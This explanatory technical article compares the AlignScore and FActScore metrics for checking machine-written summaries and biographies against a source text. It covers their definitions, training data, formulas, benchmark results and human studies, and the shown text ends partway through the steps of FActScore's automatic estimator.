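# AlignScore and FActScore: how two metrics check generated summaries against a source, and where they disagree

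## What the two metrics measure and what they check a summary against

AlignScore and FActScore, both introduced in 2023, automatically measure how accurate a machine-written text is. Each returns a number for how much of the text is supported by a second text that the user trusts. They appeal because they cost less than human checking. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check short biographies by hand, which cost about $4 per biography because an average one contained 26 to 41 separate facts and someone had to look up each of them. FActScore instead uses language models to split the text into facts and judge each one. AlignScore uses a single small model, trained for the job, and works on whole sentences.

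The trusted text goes by the name of grounding text. For a summary it is normally the document that the summary condenses. A summary is factually consistent if its grounding text supports every statement in it. An invented example shows what that asks of a metric:

> Source: "The council approved the new bridge on 4 March 2025. Construction will cost £12 million and take two years. The contractor, Harlow Ltd, is based in Leeds."
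>
> Summary: "The council approved a £12 million bridge in March 2025. Harlow Ltd, based in York, will build it in two years."

The summary wrongly puts Harlow Ltd in York. The rest follows from the source, though not from any one sentence. In the first summary sentence, the approval and the date come from the source's first sentence, and the price comes from its second. The building time and the builder's name also come from different parts of the source.

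### Contradictions, additions and word overlap

Hallucination is content that the source contradicts or does not support, so the term covers two different faults. The summary's "York" contradicts the source's "Leeds". If the summary had said that the bridge would carry trams, the source would neither contradict nor support the claim.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) divides hallucinations slightly differently, by whether they contradict the source. RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with marked errors, does the same, using labels that *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) gives as "conflict" and "baseless".

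Maynez and colleagues collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems of the time and by the BBC's own journalists. Three annotators marked whatever the article did not support. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, mostly extrinsic. So did 77% of the journalists' sentences, but those sentences introduced the articles and often added true background. In contrast, over 90% of even the best system's hallucinations were false.

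AlignScore and FActScore both count contradicted statements as not supported, so their final scores do not distinguish them from statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Older scores could not reliably find either. ROUGE, long the standard measure for summaries, counts the words and short word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. Suppose the person wrote the bridge summary above with "Leeds" in place of "York". The faulty version then shares 20 of its 21 words with the human one and gets 0.95 out of 1 on the single-word form of ROUGE. The summary "Councillors have backed a new bridge that Leeds firm Harlow Ltd will build for £12 million" contains no error but gets about 0.49. ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so a wrong city lowers the score no more than a changed preposition.

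In the BBC study, the rank correlation between ROUGE and human judgements of faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model that estimated entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another, reached 0.43. Counting the words a summary shares with the source itself also works poorly. In *TRUE* (2022), a large comparison of consistency metrics, this method averaged 63.8 on a scale where guessing scores 50, while the best entailment model scored 81.5. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), hallucination detectors for question answering appear to perform well when overlap scores determine which answers are correct, but much worse when a language model validated against human judgements does so.

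### What "reference" means

Papers on this subject use the word "reference" for two different things. In the ROUGE tradition, a reference is a human-written summary that the machine's summary should resemble. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses this sense when it lists AlignScore among six "reference-free" metrics, since AlignScore needs the source document but no human-written summary. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) calls the source document the reference, and in that sense AlignScore is not reference-free. The term "grounding text" avoids this ambiguity.

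Because AlignScore and FActScore don't compare a summary with a human-written one, they don't penalize omissions. Both measure factual precision, the share of stated facts that the grounding text supports. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system can get full marks by copying it. Similarly, "The council approved a bridge" is a poor summary of the bridge article, but neither metric would penalize it for what it leaves out.

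### Supported by a text, or true

AlignScore and FActScore were designed with different grounding texts in mind. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the AlignScore paper, restates the idea behind that metric. A second text is aligned with a first if the first supports all the information in it. Given "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby", the statement "I have been in the US" is aligned. "Kentucky has the best fried chicken" is not, because it can't be inferred from the first text. The paper also labels "I have been in Europe" a contradiction, which is debatable because a person can have been to both places, and the example shows how much these labels depend on the reader. To score a summary, AlignScore takes the source document as the first text and the summary as the second.

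Min and colleagues first used FActScore to check language models' biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, so there was no source document to summarize. They chose biographies because they contain specific, objective claims, and Wikipedia because it covers people well and seldom contradicts itself. They thought the method would work in other fields, with news articles or scientific papers as the knowledge source, but left most of that to later work. Applying FActScore to summaries therefore requires adapting it. The obvious way is to replace Wikipedia with the source document. The alternative is to keep an outside knowledge source, but then the score measures whether that source supports the summary's claims, not whether the document does.

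The choice of grounding text can also change which summaries score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applied FActScore and three similar methods to summaries, using external knowledge as the grounding text, and human summaries scored higher than model summaries by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. Earlier studies had found the models more consistent. The paper's explanation is that people tend to add outside information deliberately, as context, while models more often make it up. Checking against the source alone therefore penalises human writers more.

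Suppose Harlow Ltd moved its head office to York last month. "Based in York" would now be true, but the bridge summary would be as inconsistent with its source as before. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) calls such a summary accurate but inconsistent. A summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source is consistent but inaccurate.

A summary may add true information that isn't in its source. *TRUE* counts this as an error, on the grounds that truth in the "real world" depends on what the person judging knows and believes. Maynez and colleagues would accept a true addition if it improves the summary. This looks like a disagreement about what summaries are for, which no experiment will settle. Min and colleagues are closer to *TRUE*, since they check whether a source chosen by the user supports a fact.

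A language model acting as judge may confuse whether a document supports a summary with whether the summary is true. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini documents altered to contradict well-known facts, each with one summary that matched the document and one that matched the real world. The model scored the true but unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases. That rate is low, but with unaltered documents the model preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases.

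### The four steps

Both metrics check statements against a grounding text. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a later checking model of the same name, describes this operation as common to many kinds of fact-checking tasks. Each metric also has to specify what counts as one statement, where to look for evidence, and how to combine many verdicts into one number.

| Step | AlignScore | FActScore |
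|---|---|---|
| Choose a unit | A sentence of the summary | An atomic fact: a short statement carrying one piece of information |
| Find evidence | Cut the source into chunks short enough for the model | Retrieve passages from the knowledge source |
| Judge support | A trained model, the alignment function, gives a score | A judge model answers true or false |
| Aggregate | Take the best chunk for each sentence, then average | Take the share of supported facts |

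Earlier metrics also checked summaries against a source. Entailment-based metrics, of which SummaC is the best known, use a model to judge whether the source entails the summary. Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and compare those answers with the ones the summary gives.

An example from Laban and colleagues shows why the unit of comparison matters. They had a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the document. When they gave an entailment model the whole document and the whole summary at once, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then paired every summary sentence with every document sentence and kept the best score for each summary sentence. The scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence was easy to spot. Averaging them gave the whole summary 0.67, which reflects that most of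 it was supported, but the summary is still inconsistent under the definition in TRUE.

Smaller units also require more checks. *MiniCheck* calculates that a biography with 26 to 41 atomic facts takes 130 to 205 checks if each fact is compared with five passages.

### How researchers test a metric

To test a metric, researchers collect texts with their grounding texts, ask people to label each pair as consistent or inconsistent, and measure how well the metric's scores match the labels. Three collections are often used. The SummaC benchmark combines six datasets of news summaries. TRUE has eleven datasets and adds dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. LLM-AggreFact, released with MiniCheck, began with ten datasets of claims, most of them written by language models that were recent at the time, and had eleven by the time of *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025). *What Do Claim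 Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that most of LLM-AggreFact calls for picking out direct evidence, so it is not the hardest test.

Most results are reported as AUC-ROC or accuracy. AUC-ROC is the chance that a metric scores a random consistent example above a random inconsistent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (papers often multiply it by 100). *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark that pairs summaries with minimally altered, unfaithful versions, uses AUC-ROC because it requires no cut-off between pass and fail. But a person who has to accept or reject a summary needs a cut-off, and *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) argues that a good AUC-ROC doesn't guarantee good accuracy once someone picks that cut-off.

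Balanced accuracy includes the cut-off. It is the average of two rates, the share of consistent examples that the metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Here TP and TN count the consistent and inconsistent examples that the metric labels correctly, FN counts the consistent examples it labels inconsistent, and FP counts the inconsistent examples it labels consistent. The averaging matters because the datasets are lopsided. In one part of the SummaC benchmark, about 91% of the summaries are consistent, so a program that always answered "consistent" would have a plain accuracy of about 91% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

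On LLM-AggreFact, with the cut-off fixed at 0.5, *MiniCheck* reported an average balanced accuracy of 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. AlignScore's results ranged from 52.4% on one set of news summaries, hardly better than guessing, to 85.3% on a set of answers to search queries. Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of mistake a checker makes. Godbole and Jia point out that two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy when one accepts too much and the other rejects too much.

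The examples above are single cases. Min and colleagues mainly tested whether the average score over many biographies comes close to the human average for the same system, and whether the scores rank systems in the right order. People had judged 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies to be supported. An automatic version that used a small open model as judge, plus a second statistical check, estimated 41.1%, while a version with ChatGPT as judge estimated 47.6%. Yet ChatGPT was the better judge of individual facts. Its estimate was further off because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, while the other version's mistakes cancelled out. A metric can therefore rank systems well and still misjudge many individual facts, which is a problem for anyone checking a single summary. Min and colleagues warn that their estimator is "not perfect in individual judgments".

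Some of the human labels are also wrong or ambiguous. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used language models to pick out 344 suspicious examples from a set of 1,749 across 14 benchmarks, then reviewed those 344 by hand. They judged 117 to be mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, together about 16% of the whole set. In one ambiguous case, the right label depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. After these problems were fixed, a version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers. The true share of bad labels is probably higher, because the review would have missed any wrong label that the language models agreed with.

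*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) similarly reports that when language models and the original annotators disagreed about whether something was a hallucination, human adjudicators mostly sided with the models. The adjudicators also often disagreed with one another, and the paper suggests this was partly because they had different ideas of what a hallucination is.

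## How AlignScore computes a score

AlignScore depends on alignment: a text b is aligned with a text a if a supports all the information in b. Alignment can hold in one direction but not the other. "The council approved a bridge" is aligned with the bridge article from the earlier example, but the article is not aligned with that sentence, because the sentence doesn't include the price, the date or the name of the contractor. The alignment function estimates how likely b is to be aligned with a.

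Labelling faulty summaries by hand is slow and expensive. But researchers had already labelled millions of text pairs for other purposes, such as question answering, and many of those labels show roughly whether one text supports the other. AlignScore converts these pairs to one format and trains a single model on all of them.

### Turning other tasks into text pairs

Zha and colleagues describe the conversion for their follow-up model, ALIGN:

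| Task | Text a | Text b | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Premise | Hypothesis | Aligned, contradict or neutral |
| Fact verification | Evidence | Claim | Aligned, contradict or neutral |
| Paraphrase detection | One sentence | Another sentence | Aligned or not |
| Semantic similarity | One sentence | Another sentence | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Question answering | Passage | Question plus a candidate answer | Aligned or not |
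| Retrieval | Document | Search query | Aligned or not |
| Coreference | Passage with a pronoun | The passage with a name in place of the pronoun | Aligned or not |
| Summarization | Document | Summary | Aligned or not |

Question answering takes the most work. With the bridge article as the passage, "Where is Harlow Ltd based? Leeds" is aligned and "Where is Harlow Ltd based? York" is not. ALIGN joins the question to the answer. AlignScore used another model to rewrite the two as a statement, according to Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, who later retrained AlignScore and described the work in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024).

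Many question-answering datasets contain only correct answers, so they have no examples of unaligned text. To make some, Zha and colleagues removed the correct answer from the passage and had a model answer the question anyway. They also made paraphrases by translating Wikipedia text into another language and back. To make unsupported text, they hid a quarter of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in text b and had a small model fill the gaps.

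Some tasks fit this conversion only loosely. A search query such as "bridge contractor Leeds" doesn't state anything that a document could support, so the label indicates whether the document is useful to the person searching. Paraphrases have to contain the same information as each other, while a summary leaves out most of its source.

### The model and its loss

The alignment function is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that processes text but does not generate it. The large version has 355 million parameters. The model has three output layers, or heads, one for each kind of label in the converted datasets. The first gives probabilities for "aligned" and "not aligned", the second for "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral", and the third gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

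Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its outputs move away from the labels. For ALIGN, Zha and colleagues add up the losses of the three heads:

L = λ₁ L(three-way) + λ₂ L(two-way) + λ₃ L(regression)

with λ₁ = 1/log 3, λ₂ = 1/log 2 and λ₃ = 1. They took these weights from earlier work on training one model for many tasks.

The first two losses are cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that guesses evenly among three labels gives each a probability of 1/3, so its loss is log 3, or about 1.10. With two labels, the loss from guessing is log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the three-way loss by log 3 and the two-way loss by log 2 makes both guessing losses equal 1. Without the division, three-way examples would count for more only because they have more possible labels.

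The weights also change the loss for a given probability. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, the weighted loss is about 0.32 on a three-way example and 0.51 on a two-way one. The lower three-way loss makes sense, since 0.7 is a bigger improvement on guessing with three options than with two.

The regression head's loss is the squared difference between the predicted and labelled similarity. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed 1 and a weight of 1 is reasonable. The loss also has little influence, because only two of ALIGN's datasets have similarity scores and together they contain about 10,000 examples.

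To check a summary, the metric needs only one of these outputs, the three-way head's probability for "aligned". "Contradict" and "neutral" lower it equally.

### Two training sets

AlignScore and ALIGN are different models, although papers do not always distinguish them. AlignScore's training set has 4.7 million examples, and ALIGN's has 5.9 million from 28 datasets. Both use at most 500,000 examples from any one dataset. Zha and colleagues set this limit for ALIGN to save computing time, but it also kept the largest datasets from dominating the training set. One retrieval collection had 5 million examples, while the smallest datasets had about 4,000.

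Sources differ on how many datasets were used to train AlignScore. Wang and colleagues write "more than 30" in one place and 28 in another. *CHI* (2026), which proposes a newer summary metric, gives 15 and describes them all as entailment datasets, which can't be right because the data also covered question answering, retrieval and paraphrase. All these sources give the same total of 4.7 million examples. Training took five days on eight V100 graphics processors, according to Wang and colleagues.

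### From pairs to a score

RoBERTa can read at most 512 tokens at once, and many news articles are longer. Cutting off the end would throw away evidence, so AlignScore works in four steps:

1. Split the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the alignment function on every pair of one chunk and one sentence.
3. For each sentence, keep the score from the chunk that supports it best.
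4. Average these best scores over the sentences.

If the source has chunks a₁, a₂ and so on, the summary has n sentences b₁ to bₙ, and f is the probability of "aligned", then

AlignScore(a, b) = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ f(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The score is therefore a mean of maxima. One text version of the ALIGN paper prints the formula with two maxima, which would give a summary the score of its best sentence alone. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's explanation describes an average. Wang and colleagues also describe an average, and *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) prints the formula as a mean of maxima.

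The bridge source fits in one chunk, so its two-sentence summary needs only two checks. Suppose the alignment function gives probabilities (invented here) of 0.96 to "The council approved a £12 million bridge in March 2025" and 0.08 to "Harlow Ltd, based in York, will build it in two years". The score is their mean, (0.96 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.52.

The second sentence scores near zero because it names the wrong city. The source supports the builder's name and the building time, but alignment requires support for all the information in the sentence. The first sentence's higher score raises the average, so the summary would pass a cut-off of 0.5 despite its error.

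To see what the maximum does, suppose those three source sentences open a 1,000-token article about the council meeting, which AlignScore splits into three chunks:

| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Chunks 2 and 3 are about other business, so they support neither sentence. Averaging across chunks would give the first sentence only 0.34, and a supported sentence would score lower as the article got longer. Taking the maximum avoids this, but it also means a sentence scores well only if a single chunk supports all of it.

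The number of checks is the number of source chunks times the number of summary sentences, so a ten-chunk source and a five-sentence summary require 50. Zha and colleagues warn that the method is therefore slow when the text being checked is long.

They also assume that each summary sentence makes sense alone. "It will cost £12 million" does not, because "it" refers to something in the previous sentence, which is not part of the alignment function's input. *MiniCheck* tested how much this matters by having GPT-4 rewrite claims so that they could stand alone. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each of seven datasets, but AlignScore's average balanced accuracy did not change. The paper suggests that checking models may infer the missing context fairly well. This is plausible for a short passage about one subject, where "it" could refer to only a few things.

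### Why the average and not the minimum

One unsupported sentence makes a whole summary inconsistent, which is a reason to use the lowest sentence score instead of the average. For the bridge summary, that would be 0.08. Zha and colleagues compared the two rules using ALIGN. On the SummaC benchmark they nearly tied, with an AUC-ROC (times 100, as in the rest of this section) of 89.0 for the average and 89.1 for the minimum. The average did better on TRUE, 87.2 to 86.2, and its scores correlated slightly better with human ratings on seven other datasets.

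The AlignScore paper attributes this to noise in the alignment function, which sometimes gives a low score to a sentence that the source supports. With the minimum, one such mistake determines the whole score, whereas averaging reduces its effect.

The human labels may be another reason. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether people who label whole summaries reject every summary with a bad sentence. They had five language models judge individual sentences in four benchmarks, then compared the average and the minimum of those judgements with the human label for the whole summary. The average correlated better than the minimum with the human labels for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

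Noise in the models' judgements could produce the same pattern, since it hurts the minimum more. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked a sample of sentences by hand and found the models' error rates low enough to rule out this explanation. They also reviewed some summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful to the source.

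So people seem to forgive an isolated error at least sometimes, and a metric that averages sentence scores will match their judgments more often. The small advantage of averaging in ALIGN's tests is therefore weak evidence that averaging finds errors better. Someone who needs every sentence to be right should also look at the lowest sentence score, which AlignScore computes before averaging.

### ALIGN's results in 2023

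ALIGN did better than earlier metrics of similar size. It scored 89.0 on SummaC, while UniEval, the best of the others, scored 84.6. On TRUE, ALIGN scored 87.2 and QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, scored 80.1. This second comparison is not quite fair, because three of the eleven datasets in TRUE also supplied training data for ALIGN. Without those three, ALIGN's lead shrinks from 7.1 points to 4.0 (83.4 against 79.4).

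Zha and colleagues also looked for test examples that shared a run of words with the training data. Removing these lowered ALIGN's results by only 0.1 points on average across all their tests, so memorized examples probably don't explain its performance.

ALIGN also performed about as well as much larger models of the time. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.57 on one set of news summaries and 0.72 on another, compared with 0.54 and 0.69 for G-EVAL, a method that prompts GPT-4 to rate a text. On a third set, G-EVAL scored 0.51 and ALIGN 0.48.

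To find out which training tasks helped, Zha and colleagues trained a smaller version with 125 million parameters, adding tasks in stages:

| Training tasks | SummaC | TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment only | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| Plus fact verification and paraphrase | 74.9 | 80.3 |
| Plus coreference, summarization, retrieval and similarity | 84.2 | 83.7 |
| Plus question answering | 85.9 | 85.3 |

With entailment data alone, the model scored about 8 points lower on both benchmarks, which supports pooling data from many tasks. Adding the second stage lowered the score on SummaC but raised it on TRUE. Zha and colleagues suspect that paraphrase data caused the fall by teaching the model that two texts should contain exactly the same information. The rise on TRUE may not mean much. The three TRUE datasets that overlap with ALIGN's training data are fact-verification and paraphrase datasets, so this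 stage trained the model on the kinds of examples it was then tested on.

When Zha and colleagues left the machine-generated examples out of the training data, the small model's average on general language tasks rose slightly, from 82.5 to 82.9. They suggested that the examples' poor quality was the cause.

### Retraining on less data

Wang and colleagues at Amazon followed up on that suspicion in 2024 and found that many of the supposedly wrong answers in AlignScore's question-answering data were similar or identical to the right ones. AlignScore was therefore trained on some correct statements labelled as not aligned. The model that turned questions and answers into statements also produced poor sentences.

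"Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency" trained a model on a cleaned subset of AlignScore's training data, and that model beat AlignScore. The subset had 452,000 examples, about a tenth of the original number. To build it, the paper removed answers that were labeled wrong but were actually correct, joined questions and answers directly, and dropped four datasets that didn't help. It kept only examples whose source text was under 512 tokens, so that the evidence couldn't be cut off, and took at most 20,000 of these from each remaining dataset.

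Their final model, LIM-RA, raised the average AUC-ROC over four benchmarks from 79.6 to 83.1. The gain was smallest on TRUE (86.2 to 87.0) and largest on LLMR (68.5 to 73.2), a collection Wang and colleagues put together mainly from hallucinations by language models.

Cleaner data explains only part of this. LIM-RA also replaced RoBERTa with DeBERTa, a newer model that had already been trained on entailment, and added synthetic examples with altered names and numbers, which AlignScore often misjudged. Wang and colleagues separated these changes on three of the benchmarks, where AlignScore averaged 83.2:

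- RoBERTa with the cleaned data reached 84.1.
- The entailment-trained DeBERTa reached 82.1 before it saw any of the cleaned data, and 86.0 afterwards.
- Adding the synthetic examples brought it to 86.4.

With the same base model, cleaning and cutting the data accounted for 0.9 of the total 3.2-point gain. This is still a striking result for a tenth of the data. Perhaps more strikingly, an off-the-shelf entailment model came within about a point of AlignScore without training on any of AlignScore's 4.7 million examples.

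The comparison may also understate AlignScore's performance. Wang and colleagues report lower figures for it than its designers did because, to treat all the models equally, they left out text clean-up that the original applies before scoring, such as removing special tokens and capitalizing the first letter. This may have lowered AlignScore's results considerably. On SummEval, a set of news summaries in TRUE, they measured 71.4 for AlignScore and 84.8 for LIM-RA, while Zha and colleagues had reported 83.8 for ALIGN. ALIGN's larger training set could account for some of the 12-point difference between 71.4 and 83.8, but formatting seems a likelier cause of most of it. Anyone who compares AlignScore figures from different papers should check whether they include the clean-up.

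### AlignScore against newer checkers

By 2024 AlignScore was no longer the most accurate small checker. *MiniCheck* trained AlignScore's model further on 14,000 synthetic examples, which raised its average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 70.4% to 72.7%. A larger model with 770 million parameters, trained on 35,000 examples, reached 74.7%, about half a point below GPT-4.

The new examples were harder than ordinary entailment data. To make one kind, GPT-4 wrote a pair of sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from both sentences together. It then wrote one document that contained all the sentences and another that left one out and so no longer supported the claim. A model has to check every fact and combine evidence from different sentences to tell the two documents apart. The improvement from so few examples suggests that AlignScore had not learned to do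 this well from its 4.7 million training examples.

The gap has since widened. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the best results on LLM-AggreFact as of November 2026. The paper's own system, which combines the answers of three models, averages 79.5%, level with the best single model, nimble-v4-max. On the ten datasets that *MiniCheck* used, nimble-v4-max averages about 78.4%, 8 points more than AlignScore.

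Most of AlignScore's deficit comes from a few datasets:

| Dataset | AlignScore | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims with their citations (WiCE) | 66.0 | 87.1 |
| Longer news summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 52.4 | 67.6 |
| Meeting summaries (TofuEval-MeetB) | 72.6 | 82.4 |
| Answers to search queries (LFQA) | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 58.3 | 60.4 |

The first two datasets account for nearly half of the total difference. Averaging may be part of the problem on the longer news summaries. They have about three sentences each, so two good sentences can keep the average above the cut-off despite a bad one. But this dataset is hard for other checkers too. GPT-4 scored only 66.7% on it in 2024, and the highest score in the table is Hobbs and Hinson's 76.5%. On ExpertQA, even the newest checkers score only slightly higher than AlignScore.

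AlignScore's remaining advantage is its low cost. The nimble model has 27 billion parameters, about 76 times as many as AlignScore. *MiniCheck* reports that checking the roughly 13,000 claims in the original test set cost $0.20 with AlignScore and $107 with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore took 0.18 seconds per example on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.29 for LIM-RA. Model prices have fallen a lot since then, but a model this small still suits jobs that require millions of checks. Cost is no reason to choose it over the *MiniCheck* models, though, since the smaller ones cost the same and the 770-million-parameter one cost $0.24.

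Researchers still use AlignScore. *FaithLens* (2025), a paper on a newer hallucination detector, includes it as a baseline beside models as recent as GPT-5.2. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses it to estimate the probability that retrieved documents support a claim. This requires well-calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of the claims scored around 0.8 should have support. AlignScore's average calibration error was 0.05, or 5 percentage points. That result is for single claims and doesn't carry over to whole summaries. The bridge summary's 0.52 is an average of two sentence scores, so it isn't the probability that the summary is consistent.

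Ye and colleagues used AlignScore as one of their main measures when they trained models to write more consistent summaries. Their largest gain was for BART, an older summarization model, whose AlignScore on BBC articles rose from 61.9 to 86.6. These summaries were one sentence long, so step 4 had nothing to average and each score was that of the best chunk. Ye and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini compare the overall quality of summaries written before and after the training. In seven of eight comparisons, it more often preferred those written before, mainly because they contained more detail. The trained models had learned to leave out details that might be wrong, which raises AlignScore because the metric doesn't penalize omissions.

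## How FActScore computes a score

AlignScore gives each sentence a single probability, so one wrong city was enough to lower the score of a sentence that was otherwise right. FActScore splits the sentence into atomic facts and checks each one separately. Min and colleagues chose this smaller unit because language models often put true and false claims in the same sentence. ChatGPT's biographies had an average of 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

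### The definition

A text's score is the share of its facts that the knowledge source supports. If text y has n atomic facts a₁ to aₙ, and s(a) is 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other, then

f(y) = (1/n) × Σᵢ s(aᵢ)

To apply this to the bridge summary, take the bridge article as the knowledge source and split the summary into six facts:

| Atomic fact | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The council approved a bridge. | Yes |
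| The approval came in March 2025. | Yes |
| The bridge will cost £12 million. | Yes |
| Harlow Ltd will build the bridge. | Yes |
| Harlow Ltd is based in York. | No |
| Construction will take two years. | Yes |

The source supports five of the six atomic facts, so f(y) = 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.52 in the AlignScore example. Splitting the same summary into different atomic facts could give a different score.

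Min and colleagues designed FActScore to rate language models, so they average f over many texts. The score of a model M is

FActScore(M) = mean of f(M(x)) over all prompts x that M answers

Each text counts equally in the score, whether it has 10 facts or 60. Prompts that the model doesn't answer are excluded, so a model can score higher by not answering prompts about obscure people. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of prompts answered and the average number of facts per text alongside the score.

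### What the definition assumes

The definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap with one another.

Giving every fact equal weight is a convention, and in some cases it looks wrong. The false city lowers the bridge summary's score by one sixth. If the council had actually rejected the bridge, the false claim of approval would lower the score by the same amount, even though that error seems more serious.

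Min and colleagues tested the other two assumptions by having two people label the same facts in 10% of their data. The two agreed on 96% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, 90% in ChatGPT's and 88% in those of PerplexityAI, a search engine that uses a language model to write its answers. Annotator mistakes caused only 21% of the disagreements, while about 70% concerned facts that were debatable. One such fact was that Gerhard Fischer "is an inventor". Wikipedia's article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but he commercialized the metal detector and did not invent it.

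Wikipedia's own inconsistencies accounted for another 5% of disagreements. For example, its pages gave different years for the start of Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See. So the assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues advise against using the method for nuanced or debatable claims, or with sources that often conflict.

Min and colleagues took 30 facts that Wikipedia didn't support from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, searched the web for them, and found that three were true. Gaps in Wikipedia therefore probably lower the scores a little, though 30 facts are too few for a good estimate.

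### The human study

The 183 people in the study all had Wikipedia pages and varied in nationality, profession and fame. Min and colleagues gave each of the three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name. InstructGPT then split the biographies into facts. Human annotators corrected its lists, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

Other annotators, who had fact-checking experience, then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. They could use only English Wikipedia, and a fact they couldn't verify there counted as not supported. Misleading half-truths also counted as not supported. The example in their instructions was a biography that mentions Elizabeth Taylor's divorce from Richard Burton but not their remarriage.

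| System | FActScore | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Prompts answered | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 99.5% | 26.3 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 85.8% | 34.7 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 90.7% | 40.8 |

The percentages for the three labels include unanswered prompts in the total, so the FActScore is the supported share divided by the share of prompts answered. For ChatGPT, this is 50.0 / 85.8 = 58.3%. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator and lower the score as much as unsupported ones do.

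Many irrelevant facts depend on an earlier error. One biography wrongly listed a program among the singer Ylona Garcia's appearances, then said that the program was a television show. The second statement is true but irrelevant, because Garcia wasn't in the show. Other irrelevant facts have nothing to do with the person the biography is about. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained sentences with such facts, often copied from search results, compared with about 1% for the other two systems.

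Excluding the irrelevant facts would raise the three scores to roughly 49, 65 and 85. PerplexityAI's score would rise the most, so much of its shortfall came from irrelevant facts.

PerplexityAI could have scored 100 by copying the right Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported facts. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact, as when PerplexityAI changed a baseball league's "Pitcher of the Week" to "Pitcher of the Year". Another seven required reading a whole page, usually to confirm that it didn't mention something, such as a film an actor was said to have been in. Five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes.

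Scores fell sharply for less famous people. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the most common names in the training data to 16% for the least common. Scores also fell towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that models start with facts that are common in their training data, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones.

### The automatic version

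To replace the annotators, Min and colleagues built an estimator that works as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Have a language model list the atomic facts in each sentence.
3. For each fact, retrieve five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page.
4. Show a judge model the passages and the fact, and ask "True or False?"
5. Optionally, accept the fact only if a second method also accepts it.
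6. Divide the number of accepted facts by the number of facts.

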